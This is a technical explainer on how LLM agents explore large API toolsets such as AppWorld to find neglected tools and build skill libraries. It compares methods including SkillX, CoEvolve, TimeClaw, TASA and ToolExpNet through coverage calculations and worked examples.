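| 1/rank² | 83% | 12% (56 tools) | 35% (161 tools) |

Choosing tools uniformly at random works very well, but it is slow to finish. With N = 457 tools, trying each one at least once takes N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) calls on average, or about 3,060. The first half of the tools takes about 317 of those calls. The last tool alone takes 457 on average, as many as calling every tool once in order.

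With the most skewed preferences, making ten times as many calls only triples coverage, because each new tool is less likely to be chosen than the last and most of the extra calls go to tools the explorer has already tried. Skewed preferences limit coverage more than randomness does. An explorer with no preferences would miss about nine of 457 tools, while one with strong preferences would miss about 400.

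It is unclear which row is closest to a real explorer. In the coding records that *TraceLab* examines, the three most used tools accounted for over 80% of Claude's calls, close to the 83% in the steepest case. But those agents were doing coding work with a smaller toolset, and an explorer with a profile and an instruction to look around would presumably spread its calls more widely. However, the formula assumes independent calls, while real agents repeat whole sequences, which would probably lower coverage for any given skew.

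### Loops, early stops and familiar tools

Experiments with free exploration show the same effect of habit. Ye and colleagues let Llama 3.1 8B and Claude Opus 4.5 explore ScienceWorld for up to 100 steps, and both used nearly all of them, 97.5 and 97.8 on average. Llama mostly revisited what it had already explored and discovered 33.7% of the checkpoints, while Claude kept finding new things and discovered 89.3%.

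Stopping early is a separate problem. Qwen3-4B used 88 steps in ScienceWorld but only 19 in ALFWorld, where it covered about a third of the checkpoints and left four-fifths of its budget unused. A larger budget would not help an explorer that stops this early, but a very small one can do harm. When Ye and colleagues cut exploration in ALFWorld to ten steps, the notes from both trained explorers made the agent that received them worse at its tasks. These percentages come from text games and do not carry over to API tools.

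Failed calls make repetition worse. Ye and colleagues looked at failed task runs by a model they had trained only to complete tasks. It had a repeated-action rate of 63.4% and an error-recovery rate of zero, and it often kept sending the same invalid action. For a model also trained on exploration, the rates were 24.9% and 20.1%. An explorer that repeats an invalid call uses up its steps without learning anything new about the tool.

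Having more tools can make an agent explore less. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) studies agents working on software tasks in environments where the researchers had planted the solution. Giving one agent a dedicated file-editing tool made it 13.7% to 48.3% less likely, in relative terms, to interact with a solution it had discovered. The agent had not encountered that tool in fine-tuning, so its habit of going straight to an edit probably comes from the model's original training. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests that agents have patchy knowledge of their surroundings because developers usually optimise them to finish a task in as few interactions as possible, which gives them little reason to investigate anything else.

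Some of AgentEvolver's developers reached a similar diagnosis a month later. Mai, Zhai and colleagues (2025) write in *CuES* that unguided search soon becomes inefficient because it revisits similar states and misses actions it has not seen. They give the explorer a memory of what it has already tried in similar situations.

### Calls that fail even when the explorer tries them

The 98% for uniform choice counts every tool called, whether or not the call succeeded, so the share called successfully could be much lower. Suppose every rollout in AppWorld starts logged out. To reach private data in Spotify, for example, a uniform explorer would have to call the password endpoint and later Spotify's login endpoint within 20 steps. There are 190 ways to choose an earlier and a later step out of 20, so the chance is about 190/457², or 0.09% per rollout. Over 90 rollouts, the chance is about 8%,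 so the explorer would probably never log in to Spotify, even though it would call nearly every endpoint.

A language model does much better than random exploration because it expects to have to log in. But the habits that get it past the login also narrow the range of things it tries. Flattening its preferences, for example with a much higher temperature, would widen that range but leave it stalled at preliminary steps like logging in. An explorer needs to keep its habits for those steps and drop them when it chooses what to try next.

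Logins are the most common prerequisite, but there are others. In BFCL-v3's car task, the agent that Wang and colleagues ran without skills skipped the safety steps before starting the engine. The same case also required the agent to authenticate before posting a tweet. A call can also fail because the environment lacks the data it needs. An explorer can't learn much about deleting playlists if the user has none, and it can't reply to an email in an empty inbox unless it first arranges for one to arrive.

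Sometimes the data is in a different app. Wang and colleagues describe a task that requires both the Spotify and Phone apps, in which the agent must update a Spotify playlist based on roommates' suggestions. The agent without skills got the sequence of calls wrong. An explorer with no task has even less reason to connect the two apps, so it may use each successfully and never discover what they can do together.

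Some calls also fail because the function does not exist. One lesson in AgentEvolver's store of experience for AppWorld is to look up an API's documentation before calling it if the agent hasn't confirmed that the API exists, especially when the call would delete or change something.

These failures also affect the tasks written after exploration. Mai and colleagues ran 500 exploration rollouts of up to 30 steps, then had an agent carry out each proposed task again while another model judged the result. With their default settings, 62% of tasks passed in AppWorld, but only 17% passed in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. Longer exploration made little difference in AppWorld, where the pass rate stayed between 62% and 66% with limits of 20, 30 and 40 steps. Some rejected tasks may have been badly worded or wrongly judged, so the pass rate doesn't cleanly measure blocked calls. Still, this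 explorer already remembered which actions it had tried, which suggests that avoiding repetition is not enough to make explorations usable.

More recent pipelines control the order in which an explorer tries its tools. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) starts with tools that reveal what the environment contains, then moves to those that tasks are likely to centre on. Finally, it opens the full set, giving under-used tools a higher chance of selection as coverage grows.

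## How does past experience steer an agent towards neglected tools?

Wang and colleagues steer the explorer with a record from the seed runs that separates tools that work reliably, tools that often fail, and tools that no run has called. After exploration, a model writes new tasks based on what the agent managed to do, and successful runs on those tasks add skills to the library.

One example of a neglected tool is Spotify's endpoint for downloading a subscription receipt, which the agent listed but never called in the artist task. Suppose no other seed run calls it either.

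### Turning seed runs into skills

GLM-4.6, a 2025 model that Wang and colleagues chose for its strength as an agent, runs each seed task four times, for a total of 360 rollouts on the 90 training tasks in AppWorld and 200 on the 50 in BFCL-v3. Only successful runs produce skills, so repeating a task raises the chance of learning from it. Without a skill library, GLM-4.6 succeeded in about 60% of its runs on AppWorld's Test-Normal tasks, but it solved 83% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. If the training tasks are about as hard, four runs each would produce at least one success on roughly 75 of the 90 tasks, compared with about 54 for a single run each.

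Commonplace, a knowledge-base project that reviews memory systems for agents, examined one version of Wang and colleagues' released code and found that it keeps only runs with a reward above 0.999, in practice a perfect score. A model then shortens each tool result to at most 50 words, keeping details relevant to what the agent was trying to do. This makes long trajectories manageable, but it can discard useful information the agent wasn't looking for, such as an unfamiliar field in a result.

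From the shortened trajectories, the model extracts skills at three levels.

| Level | What a skill contains | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | Ordered sub-goals for a type of task, with the key endpoints for each | No exploratory, debugging or failed steps |
| Functional | A code-like procedure for one step of a plan | Must involve more than a single call |
| Atomic | Notes and usage examples for one tool | Must centre on that tool |

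Functional and atomic skills have the same four fields: a name, a document that explains the skill, the content, and a list of the tools it uses. Both need general parameters in place of specific values. Wang and colleagues give "spotify get songs by genre" as a suitable name for a functional skill and "get pop songs" as an unsuitable one. These skills look like code, but the agent can't run them as written. In AppWorld, its prompt includes them as reference examples, with a reminder to check the real documentation.

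The code normally extracts functional skills first. It then has the model write atomic skills for any tools that appear in the successful run but in none of the functional skills extracted from it. Wang and colleagues found that performance on AppWorld dropped substantially without atomic skills. However, Qwen3-32B did best with planning skills alone, because it tended to copy the more detailed skills instead of adapting them to a new task.

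This search for gaps can't find the receipt endpoint because it compares the skills with the tools that a successful run used, and no run has used this one.

### Merging, filtering and updating the library

Successful runs often produce near-copies of the same skill. To find them, a program converts each skill's text into a vector, placing texts with similar meanings close together. It then groups the vectors using DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins closely packed points, with a threshold of 0.9. A model merges the skills in each group into a more general one, or splits up a skill that does too much. For example, a skill for finding pop songs and another for finding jazz could become one skill with genre as a parameter.

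Two filters then check the resulting skills. In the general filter, a model labels each skill "good" or "bad". It should reject a skill that imports extra Python libraries, contains a fixed value such as one person's email address, or only calls another skill. In the schema filter, a model checks each skill's calls against the tool's specification for missing or unsupported parameters, values of the wrong type, and calls in an impossible order. A login skill that passed an "email" to a function expecting a "username" should fail this check.

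Both filters have a model read the skill without running it. A skill can match the specification and still do the wrong thing, such as picking the oldest subscription when the user wants the newest. The Commonplace review also notes that the schema check is much less effective when there are no tool specifications to compare the code against.

In symbols, one round of updating is

Lₖ₊₁ = Filter(Merge(Lₖ ⊕ Extract(Sₖ, Lₖ)))

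- Lₖ is the skill library at the start of round k, and L₁ is empty.
- Sₖ is the set of successful trajectories from that round, in which the agent had Lₖ to help it.
- Extract is the model's list of proposed changes. Each one adds a skill, modifies an existing skill or keeps it unchanged.
- ⊕ applies those changes to Lₖ.
- Merge combines or splits skills, and Filter removes those that fail a check.

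The list of changes has no option to delete a skill, so a faulty skill that passes both filters stays in the library until a later round modifies or merges it.

New skills can only come from Sₖ, so more rounds on the same tasks are unlikely to produce one for the receipt endpoint. To learn about that endpoint, the agent needs a task that requires it. Wang and colleagues also warn that, with little training data, repeatedly rewriting the library this way can overfit it to the training tasks.

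### The record of tool use

Wang and colleagues sort tools into reliable, often failing and never invoked, but they give no formula for ranking them. They don't specify what failure rate counts as "often failing", or whether a failing tool should come before one the agent has never tried. Their appendix includes seven prompts, for jobs such as extracting and merging skills, but not the prompt for exploration. In the notes with their code, they describe the exploration targets slightly differently, as "under-used and failure-prone tools".

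The Commonplace review describes a component named ExperienceGuidedExplorer that compares successful trajectories with failed ones. It picks out endpoints that appear only in failed trajectories or are missing from the record, and it discourages the explorer from using endpoints that successful runs already cover.

If the code works as the review describes, it sorts tools by the outcome of whole runs, which is not the same as counting how often each tool fails. The difference matters in at least three cases:

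- An agent calls a tool eight times, and six of the calls fail. One of the two good calls comes in a run that solves its task. The tool fails often, but the comparison would treat it as covered.
- An agent calls a tool once, in a successful run. The tool is under-used, but it would also count as covered.
- A tool works every time, but only in runs that fail for some other reason. It would look like a problem tool and attract exploration it may not need.

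Sorting by whole runs takes little work because the benchmark already scores every seed run, so nobody has to judge thousands of individual calls. It also works well for finding tools like the receipt endpoint, since a tool with no calls is easy to identify from the full list. It works much less well for finding tools that the agent can use in one situation but not in others.

A more detailed record is possible. *Towards Robust Tool Use in Agents via Experience-Driven Adaptive Guidance* (2026) stores each tool call as

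E = ⟨h, m, c⟩

where h is an identifier for the call, m holds details such as its context, input and response, and c is an evaluation. To produce the evaluation, a language model answers a series of yes-or-no questions, one of which is whether the parameters have the correct format. The system files the results under the tool's name and groups calls with the same pattern of answers. A call with a "yes" to every question had suitable context, correct inputs and the expected response.

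Q yes-or-no questions about a call allow up to 2^Q patterns of answers, so five questions allow up to 32. These patterns can distinguish a missing login from wrong parameters, while a count of failures would treat them the same. The system uses its record to help agents with later tasks, though the same information could also guide an exploring agent. However, a model has to evaluate every call, and it can get the answers wrong.

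### From no calls to an atomic skill

Wang and colleagues run one exploration rollout per training task, for a total of 90 in AppWorld and 50 in BFCL-v3. They use a temperature of 1.0, as in AgentEvolver, so any change in the explorer's direction has to come from the record.

The record presumably reaches the explorer as text in its prompt. If so, it changes the probability of each action but doesn't force any of them. After reading that no run has ever called the receipt endpoint, a model may still log in first, then try that endpoint instead of the usual playlists. But it could also go back to the playlists despite having read the list of neglected tools.

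The budget is tight for a toolset as large as AppWorld's. The rough upper estimate given earlier is that the training tasks need at most 315 of the 457 endpoints, which leaves at least 142 that they don't need. To try each of those once, the explorer would have to call between one and two new endpoints per rollout on average, even if no calls failed and no tools needed more practice.

Suppose that in one rollout the agent does try the receipt endpoint. The details here are invented, but the steps follow Wang and colleagues' method. The agent reads the documentation and learns that the endpoint needs a subscription ID and a file path. It logs in to Spotify, tries a made-up ID and gets an error. It then lists the user's subscriptions and tries again with a real ID from the list, and the receipt appears among the user's files. The record now shows two calls to the endpoint, one of them successful.

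A model next writes a task that fits what the agent did, such as saving the receipt for the user's latest Spotify subscription. The task is probably possible because the agent has already downloaded a receipt. A model working from the documentation alone could easily write a task that requires a receipt that doesn't exist. Wang and colleagues built their code partly on AgentEvolver, which also writes its tasks after exploring.

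GLM-4.6 then attempts the new task with the current library, which already contains a login skill. If another model judges the run, as in AgentEvolver, a lenient judge could let a faulty procedure into the library.

The model might extract a plan from a successful run to log in, find the latest subscription, and download its receipt. Finding the latest subscription takes a call and some sorting by date, so it can become a functional skill. Downloading the receipt takes a single call, which is too simple to qualify. The successful run used the receipt endpoint, but no functional skill covers it, so the model writes an atomic skill for it.

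| Field | Possible entry for the receipt endpoint |
| --- | --- |
| Name | spotify download subscription receipt |
| Document | Saves the receipt for one subscription. Parameters: subscription ID (integer), file path (string), login token (string). Output: a confirmation message. Take the ID from the user's list of subscriptions, because an invented ID causes an error. |
| Content | List the subscriptions, choose an ID, then call the endpoint with that ID, a file path and the token. |
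| Tools | The endpoint that lists subscriptions and the one that downloads a receipt |

The warning about invented IDs could easily be lost. The agent learned it during exploration, but the skill comes from a later run on the new task. If the agent gets the ID right on the first attempt in that run, the trajectory contains no error to warn about. Wang and colleagues tell the model to leave failed steps out of plans and functional skills. Their prompt for atomic skills has no such instruction, so an atomic skill can still include the warning if the agent repeats the mistake.

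The tool can also drop out at any earlier step. The explorer may never call it, the new task may concern something else from the same rollout, the agent may fail the task, or a filter may reject the skill. If each of these four steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently, about 41% of the targeted tools would end up with a skill (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

### Rounds of exploration and retrieval

Wang and colleagues allow at most three rounds of refinement, and their code can run exploration after each one. More rounds give the agent more chances to use a neglected tool, since a skill learned in one round can help it use other tools in the next. Once the library explains how to list subscriptions, for example, the agent is less likely to waste calls on invented IDs. But a fixed limit could end exploration while the agent is still finding new skills, or let it continue after the agent has stopped finding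 them.

*TutorialGUI* (2026), which teaches agents to operate desktop software, uses a different stopping rule. It stops exploring when it can't produce another new skill that works when replayed. Only skills that pass this replay test enter its collection. Exploration starts from a verified skill, called an anchor, and looks for related operations. In ChimeraX, a program for viewing molecules, one anchor sets a molecule's surface style to "Solid". The system then proposes building on the anchor by adjusting the surface's transparency, or replacing it with the "Dot" style. When choosing anchors, the system gives priority to verified skills it hasn't yet used as anchors.

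Replay is a stronger check than SkillX's filters because the skill has to work in the actual program. Starting from a working skill should also help with prerequisites, since the software is already in a suitable state. But the search spreads outwards from the agent's existing skills, so it may take a long time to reach a feature unrelated to any of them. A list of tools the agent has never invoked identifies such a feature immediately, although the agent may then struggle to use it.

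A new skill in SkillX's library still has to reach the agent when a task needs it. The model first adapts retrieved plans into a draft for the new task, which Wang and colleagues call a pseudo-plan. The program then keeps only skills with a similarity of at least 0.45 to the search text and within 0.08 of the best match. If two skills are more than 0.95 similar to each other, it drops the one with the lower score. From the rest it selects up to eight, using a standard formula that favours variety:

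score = 0.75 × relevance − 0.25 × highest similarity to a skill already chosen

Suppose the program has already chosen a skill for listing subscriptions. Another listing skill has a relevance of 0.60 but a similarity of 0.90 to the first, so it scores 0.225. The receipt skill has a lower relevance of 0.56 but a similarity of only 0.40, so it scores 0.32 and the program chooses it next. Selecting for variety gives a skill for a rarely used tool a better chance of being chosen over several versions of a common one.

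The program retrieves skills only once, based on the user's initial request. A request to save a Spotify receipt will probably bring up the new skill, but a request to gather last month's expenses might not, even if the agent later finds that it needs the same endpoint. In that case the agent has to rely on the documentation, as it did before it explored.

### An illustrative rule for dividing exploration

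Since Wang and colleagues give no ranking formula, a developer who wants to reproduce their approach has to decide how much exploration each tool should get. One simple possibility is to give tool t the weight

wₜ = 1/√(nₜ + 1) + (fₜ + 1)/(nₜ + 2)

where nₜ is the number of recorded calls and fₜ is the number that failed. This rule is only an illustration and does not describe SkillX's own method. The explorer would choose each target with a probability proportional to its weight. For a set of three tools, the result is as follows.

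| Tool's record | Calls | Failures | First term | Second term | Weight | Share of exploration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reliable | 40 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 8% |
| Often failing | 8 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 37% |
| Never invoked | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 54% |

The first term favours tools with few calls. It falls quickly at first and then more slowly, because the agent usually learns more from the tenth call to a tool than from the hundredth. The square root matches how statistical uncertainty shrinks, since halving the uncertainty in an estimated success rate takes about four times as many calls.

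The second term favours tools that fail. It is a tool's failure rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to its record. Without that adjustment, the rate would be 0/0 for a tool with no calls and 100% for a tool with one failed call. With it, the rates are 50% and 67%, which better reflect the lack of evidence about either tool.

The weights change as the agent gains experience. After the exploration rollout above, the receipt endpoint has two calls and one failure, so its weight falls from 1.50 to 1.08. If the agent then calls it successfully in four runs of the new task, the weight drops to 0.63. The reliable tool keeps a small share, so the agent occasionally has a chance to discover a new option or notice that the tool has changed.

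In a large toolset, the rule can leave little exploration for failing tools if many others have never been invoked. Suppose that 287 of AppWorld's 457 endpoints had no calls, 20 had the failing tool's record and 150 had the reliable tool's. The never-invoked endpoints would get 89% of the exploration and the failing ones only 4%. Out of 90 rollouts, the 20 failing endpoints would share about four. A developer could avoid this by reserving a fixed share of rollouts for each group.

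The rule also depends on an accurate count of failures. When calls fail without an error message, fₜ stays at zero and the tool loses weight with every bad call. Because the rule scores each tool separately, it also can't identify two reliable tools that the agent has never used together.

A broken tool causes the opposite problem. All its calls fail, so its second term approaches 1 and its weight never falls below 1. After 100 failed calls its weight is still 1.09, while a tool with 100 successful calls has a weight of 0.11. If an agent had 39 such working tools and one broken one, the broken tool would receive about 20% of the exploration.

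One way to limit this waste is to replace the second term with 4p(1 − p), where p is the adjusted failure rate, (fₜ + 1)/(nₜ + 2). This expression is highest when half the calls fail and close to zero when nearly all fail or nearly all succeed. After 100 calls, the broken tool and the working one would each have a weight of 0.14.

The new version would also give up on a working tool if every call failed because the agent never logged in, since the tool's counts would be identical to those of a broken one. The error messages may distinguish the two cases, since one might refer to a missing login and the other to a server fault. A developer could therefore suspend a tool after, say, ten identical errors in a row and let the agent retry it after learning a new skill for the same app.

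## What other signals can choose what to explore next?

SkillX picks its exploration targets based on how earlier runs with each tool went. Other systems use other signals, such as how many times the agent has called a tool, or whether it now fails at tasks it used to solve. Only some of these signals can lead an agent to a tool it has never called, like Spotify's receipt endpoint.

### Counts of use

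Counting is a traditional way to guide exploration in reinforcement learning. As *Count Counts* (2025) explains, count-based methods give an agent extra reward for reaching states it has rarely or never visited. Exact counts help little when nearly every state is new, so some methods train a separate model to estimate "pseudo-counts", which takes a lot of computing. Tools are much easier to count because they come as a fixed list of names.

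*TimeClaw* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses counts to hide popular tools. Its agent analyses time series, such as share prices and temperatures, with tools that include several forecasting models. During exploration, the agent has to produce at least two different valid solutions to each practice problem and compare them with the known answer. It learns little from the comparison if the solutions rely on the same tools. Liu and colleagues call this problem "tool-prior collapse": a few tools happen to work early on, and the agent settles on them before it has enough evidence to prefer them.

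To prevent this, the system starts sub-agents that can each use only part of the toolset. Suppose the agent has used tool i nᵢ times on this type of task, and has used the least popular competing tool n_min times. Tool i then stays visible with probability

p_keep(i) = ((1 + n_min) / (1 + nᵢ))^α

where α > 0 sets how strongly the rule penalises frequent use. A separate rule exempts tools that the task can't do without, for which p_keep is always 1.

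For example, suppose α is 1 and the least-used tool has no calls. A tool with one call then stays visible half the time, a tool with four calls 20% of the time, and a tool with 19 calls 5% of the time. The tool with no calls always stays visible. The rule makes a first call to it more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the sub-agent doesn't have to call it. Liu and colleagues report that hiding tools raised early tool coverage and reduced the share of calls to the five most-used tools.

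The exemption would matter a great deal in AppWorld, because hiding the popular password and login endpoints would block the explorer's access to nearly all private data.

A tool that doesn't suit the task can cause trouble, because n_min stays at zero as long as the agent sensibly ignores it. Suppose an agent has called ten tools 19 times each and has never called an eleventh, which is useless for the problem. With α = 1, a sub-agent would have an average of 1.5 tools available, made up of the useless one and an average of 0.5 of the other ten. The count also doesn't reflect results, so the rule would be just as likely to hide a tool that had worked all 19 times as one that had failed every time.

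In a system by Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think in Strategies, Act with Tools*, a program chooses the tool and calls it, so an untried tool does not depend on the model's willingness to try it. The system, TASA, works on optimisation problems such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Its tools are procedures that change a candidate solution. A language model first chooses one of four strategies: rebuild the solution, repair a broken constraint, polish a good solution, or escape from a region where the search has stalled. The planner then considers only Cₖ, the set of tools that suit both the problem and the strategy at step k, and follows this rule:

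- If Cₖ contains any tools with no calls, choose one of those at random, each with equal probability.
- Otherwise, with probability ε, choose at random among the tools in Cₖ with the fewest calls. With probability 1 − ε, choose the tool with the highest priority.

The priority of tool t is

pₖ(t) = α r̄ₜ + (1 − α) rₜᵐᵃˣ − λζₜ

Here r̄ₜ is the tool's average past gain, rₜᵐᵃˣ is its largest gain, and ζₜ is the number of calls in a row without improvement. The settings α (unrelated to TimeClaw's) and λ control how much each part counts. A tool that once produced a large gain therefore keeps a high priority for a while, but loses it if it stops helping.

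With this rule, the planner tries new tools very efficiently. If all of AppWorld's 457 endpoints were in one candidate set, it would call each of them within 457 steps, far fewer than uniform random choice needs. But if the model never chooses the "escape" strategy, any tool that belongs only to that strategy stays untried. Li and colleagues prove that the search eventually settles on a solution that none of its tools can improve, provided that exploration continues across strategies. The rule for choosing tools can't ensure that it does.

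An untried tool also loses its priority after one call. That is reasonable in TASA, where a single call shows how much a tool improves a solution. It would work less well for the receipt endpoint, whose first call might fail because the agent invented a subscription ID. The agent would then retry the endpoint only on one of its occasional exploratory steps. If ε were 0.1, giving all 457 endpoints a second call this way would take roughly 4,570 steps.

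### Failure and instability

A count can only rise, so it can't show when training has made an agent worse at using a tool. In *CoEvolve*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) train an agent by reinforcement learning and use its latest runs to decide what to explore next. They start with 100 tasks that a model wrote after unguided exploration. Every ten training steps, they look for weaknesses in the agent's recent runs, explore around them, and add new tasks to the training set.

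The first weakness they look for is forgetting. For each task or type of task, the system keeps the most recent W scores, which run from 0 to 1:

H = {sₜ₋W₊₁, …, sₜ}

The forgetting signal fires if

some sᵢ in H is at least 0.5, and s_now < 0.5

where s_now is the score of the current run. In other words, the agent solved the task not long ago and has now failed it.

The boundary signal compares runs by the same version of the agent. The agent attempts each task K times, with K = 8 in these experiments, and each run τ receives a score R̃(τ) between 0 and 1. The signal fires if there are two runs i and j such that

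R̃(τᵢ) > 0.5 and R̃(τⱼ) < 0.5

Success scores 1 and failure scores 0 here, so any mix of the two triggers the signal. The system then keeps all eight trajectories, including the successful ones, for a model to analyze.

Both signals can also fire by chance. If the agent succeeds with the same probability p in each run, the probability that the boundary signal fires is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is 99% for a task the agent solves half the time and still 57% for one it solves 90% of the time, which may be one reason boundary signals were the most common kind, at 51.4% of all signals on AppWorld and 45.5% on BFCL-v3. With a steady 50% success rate, an agent that has forgotten nothing would still trigger the forgetting signal about 48% of the time, by failing after at least one success in its previous five runs.

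Forgetting and boundary signals both require at least one success, so neither can select a task that the agent has always failed. This includes any task that depends on a tool the agent never finds. The signals therefore direct exploration to tasks at the edge of the agent's ability, which is sensible for quick improvement but poorly suited to finding tools the agent has never invoked.

When a signal fires, a model reads the whole trajectory and writes a brief for the explorer. The brief summarises what happened, gives a likely cause of the failure or instability, and lists what to explore and which mistakes to avoid. The explorer, Qwen3-Max, makes several independent runs from the same brief, with instructions that depend on the signal. For a boundary signal, it tries slight variations of the task to find out what separates success from failure. For a forgetting signal, it practises the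 operations that failed, builds up from simple to complex uses, and connects them to "related operations".

The mention of related operations means the forgetting signal could lead an agent to a new tool. For example, an agent that had forgotten how to list a user's subscriptions might practise that and then download a receipt. But this would be luck, since the brief would not identify the receipt endpoint as unused.

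A model next groups the explorer's actions and results, and turns them into tasks with reference solutions. Each task must have a clear completion condition and a solution of at least three steps. In one such task, the agent must like every song in the user's Spotify queue that the user has not already liked. To do this, it has to fetch both the queue and the liked songs, and compare them. For comparison, Yang and colleagues show an original AppWorld task, in which the agent must find how many people follow the artist of the current song.

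Before a task enters the training set, an agent attempts it with access to the reference solution. The system keeps the task if the agent completes it, or if the run fails but the environment returns a positive reward. The second condition is looser and could let in some faulty tasks. This validation still seems worthwhile, because removing it lowered the trained agent's success rate on AppWorld from 35.71% to 27.38%.

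Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the signals depend on the agent that produces the runs. Early in training, when the agent still fails most tasks, the signals may be noisy or incomplete. An agent that fails every run would produce no forgetting or boundary signals, even though it has the most to learn.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ToolExpNet*, apply a failure signal to pairs of tools. They examined the mistakes GPT-4o made on tasks that use a film database's API. In 72% of the failures, the model either confused two similar tools or ignored a dependency between tools. For instance, it tried to fetch the details of *Titanic* without first searching for the film's ID. Practising each tool separately may not correct either mistake.

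ToolExpNet uses the documentation to link tools before any exploration takes place. Two tools get a similarity link if the similarity of their descriptions exceeds 0.8. They get a dependency link if one tool's output includes a type of data that the other takes as input. Each link e starts with a weight w(e) of 1, and a program draws links for practice with probability

P(e) = w(e) / Σ w(e′)

where the sum covers all links of the same type. For each pair it draws, a model writes user requests and the correct tool calls for them. Another model, which has access to the whole toolset, then tries to fulfil the requests. Its error rate updates the link's weight, so the pairs that cause more mistakes come up more often. After practice, a model rewrites the guidance for each tool to explain how it differs from similar tools and what has to come before it.

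The starting weight affects how often the agent tries tools it has never called. If the latest error rate replaces the old weight, an untried pair has the same weight as a pair the agent gets wrong every time. Untried pairs therefore get high priority without a separate rule for novelty. A pair with a 50% error rate is half as likely to come up, and a pair with no errors would never come up again.

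A tool without a link can't be drawn for practice, however useful it is. The system can still add it to the network with a similarity link if the agent confuses it with another tool during practice. The system also removes a dependency link if practice shows that the two tools don't depend on each other. AppWorld might start with too many links, because many of its endpoints probably return or accept integers, and matching by data type could link a large share of all possible pairs. Two of the toolsets that Zhang and colleagues tested were much smaller, with 54 and 40 tools.

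Sampling pairs can also pick out tools that work separately but fail together, which SkillX's tool-by-tool record would miss.

### Rarity and memory

CoEvolve has a third signal, for rare behaviour. The system extracts patterns of action from the agent's trajectories and counts them. Let c_p be the number of times it has observed pattern p, and N the total number of patterns observed. Once N reaches a minimum, the rare signal fires if

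c_p / N < θ/100 and c_p > 0

where θ is a percentage, for example 5. With 1,000 observations, any pattern that has occurred between one and 49 times would count as rare. The explorer then tries variations of the pattern, with different parameters and edge cases.

The condition c_p > 0 means that the rare signal can't flag a never-invoked tool. The condition has a practical purpose, because the explorer's brief summarises a trajectory, and a tool with no calls has none. A developer could get around this by adding every tool on the full list with a count of zero and writing the brief from the documentation. The signal would then also flag tools that SkillX classes as never invoked.

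Yang and colleagues describe rare patterns as ones that recur in several trajectories, which would exclude accidents, but under their formula a pattern can qualify after one occurrence. The 5% threshold is also loose for a large toolset, because at most 20 patterns can each make up 5% or more of the total. If each of AppWorld's 457 endpoints were its own pattern, at least 437 would fall below the threshold, and the signal would be little help in choosing which to explore first. Rare signals were the least common of the three types in the experiments, so the patterns are probably broader than single endpoints.

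Memory of past attempts can also direct exploration, by steering a model away from things it has already tried. *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2024; a different team from SkillX's) introduced this approach to tool learning under the name "simulated trial and error". For each tool, a model reads the description and imagines a request a user might make. It tries to fulfil the request with up to four calls, then reflects on whether it succeeded. Four such trials make up an episode, and each tool gets 15 episodes, or 60 trials.

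The model's short-term memory contains the full record of recent trials in the same episode, so the model can learn from details such as error messages. Its long-term memory spans all episodes but contains only past requests and whether the model judged them fulfilled. The model is instructed to start each trial by imagining a request unlike any of these past requests.

A case study of a weather tool shows what each memory contributes. With long-term memory, every request had a different combination of place, time and weather attribute. Without it, only 71.7% of the trials had distinct subjects. Short-term memory helped the model explore the tool in more depth, asking about 16 attributes, including humidity and visibility. Without short-term memory, the model mostly asked about the weather in general. It also kept giving dates as days of the week, which the tool doesn't accept, and the share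 of usable examples fell from 78.3% to 51.7%.

The difference also appeared in a model trained on the examples. Llama-2-Chat-7B, a small model from 2023, made the correct call 73.3% of the time after training on examples from the full method. The rate was 59.7% when the explorer had no long-term memory and 53.9% when it had no short-term memory. These figures cover 50 tools, so the benefit extended beyond weather forecasts.

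Simulated trial and error goes through the whole list of tools, so memory affects only which uses of each tool the model tries. Every tool gets 60 trials, which guarantees that the model will practise with tools it has never called. At that rate, AppWorld's 457 endpoints would need 27,420 trials, many of them on tools the agent already uses well. SkillX used 90 exploration rollouts. The 50 tools in simulated trial and error were mostly simple ones, such as search engines and encyclopedias, so a trial was presumably less likely to fail because of a missing login or an empty account.

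Zhang and colleagues later adapted trial and error in ToolExpNet, which practises with pairs of tools, partly because earlier methods studied each tool in isolation. Fang and colleagues train agents in "tool trialing", which means making a plausible call, reading the error, and correcting the choice of tool or its arguments. They aim to cut wasteful trials without discouraging the ones an unfamiliar tool requires, so that, for example, experience with Amazon's product search helps the agent work out Spotify's song search.

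Mai and colleagues, in CuES, tie the explorer's memory to its current situation. At each state s, the explorer receives a list A(s) of the actions it can carry out immediately. It also receives M(s), the actions that earlier runs took in similar states of the same environment, and it prefers actions that are in A(s) but not in M(s). After it takes an action a, the system updates the memory:

M(s) ← M(s) ∪ {a}

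The memory also records whether the action worked, with a brief description of the result. A second memory lists the tasks the model has already written for that environment, so that the model doesn't write them again.

This method can reach a never-called tool as soon as the tool appears among the available actions. In AppWorld, the explorer might have to log in to Spotify before the receipt endpoint became a realistic choice, but from then on the method would favor that endpoint over the usual playlist calls. However, an action tried in one environment counts as new in another, so the explorer can repeat the same popular call in each new environment and still leave other tools untried. A count across all environments would expose this repetition.

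CuES also tries to draw the explorer's attention to different areas by giving it a few random concepts from a description of the environment, such as types of object or action. Adding the concepts made the tasks more varied in WebShop, where the average similarity between a task and its nearest neighbours fell from 0.68 to 0.56, but not in AppWorld, where it stayed at 0.65. Mai and colleagues' main ablations vary the use of concepts and the length of exploration but not the memory, so they don't show how much of the variety comes from remembering past actions.

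### Closeness to known skills

An explorer can also work outwards from what the agent already knows. *TutorialGUI* takes its first skills from official tutorials for six applications, then tests each one in the program. Tutorials cover only some of what an application can do, so they leave gaps much like those left by seed demonstrations. To fill them, the system takes a verified skill as an anchor and looks for new operations in three directions:

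- Forward exploration looks for operations that use what the anchor produced. If the system worked with Spotify's endpoints, it could go from listing subscriptions to downloading the receipt for one of them.
- Backward exploration looks for operations that supply what the anchor needs, such as another way to reach the required starting state.
- Lateral exploration looks for alternatives and neighbouring functions, such as removing a song from a playlist instead of adding one.

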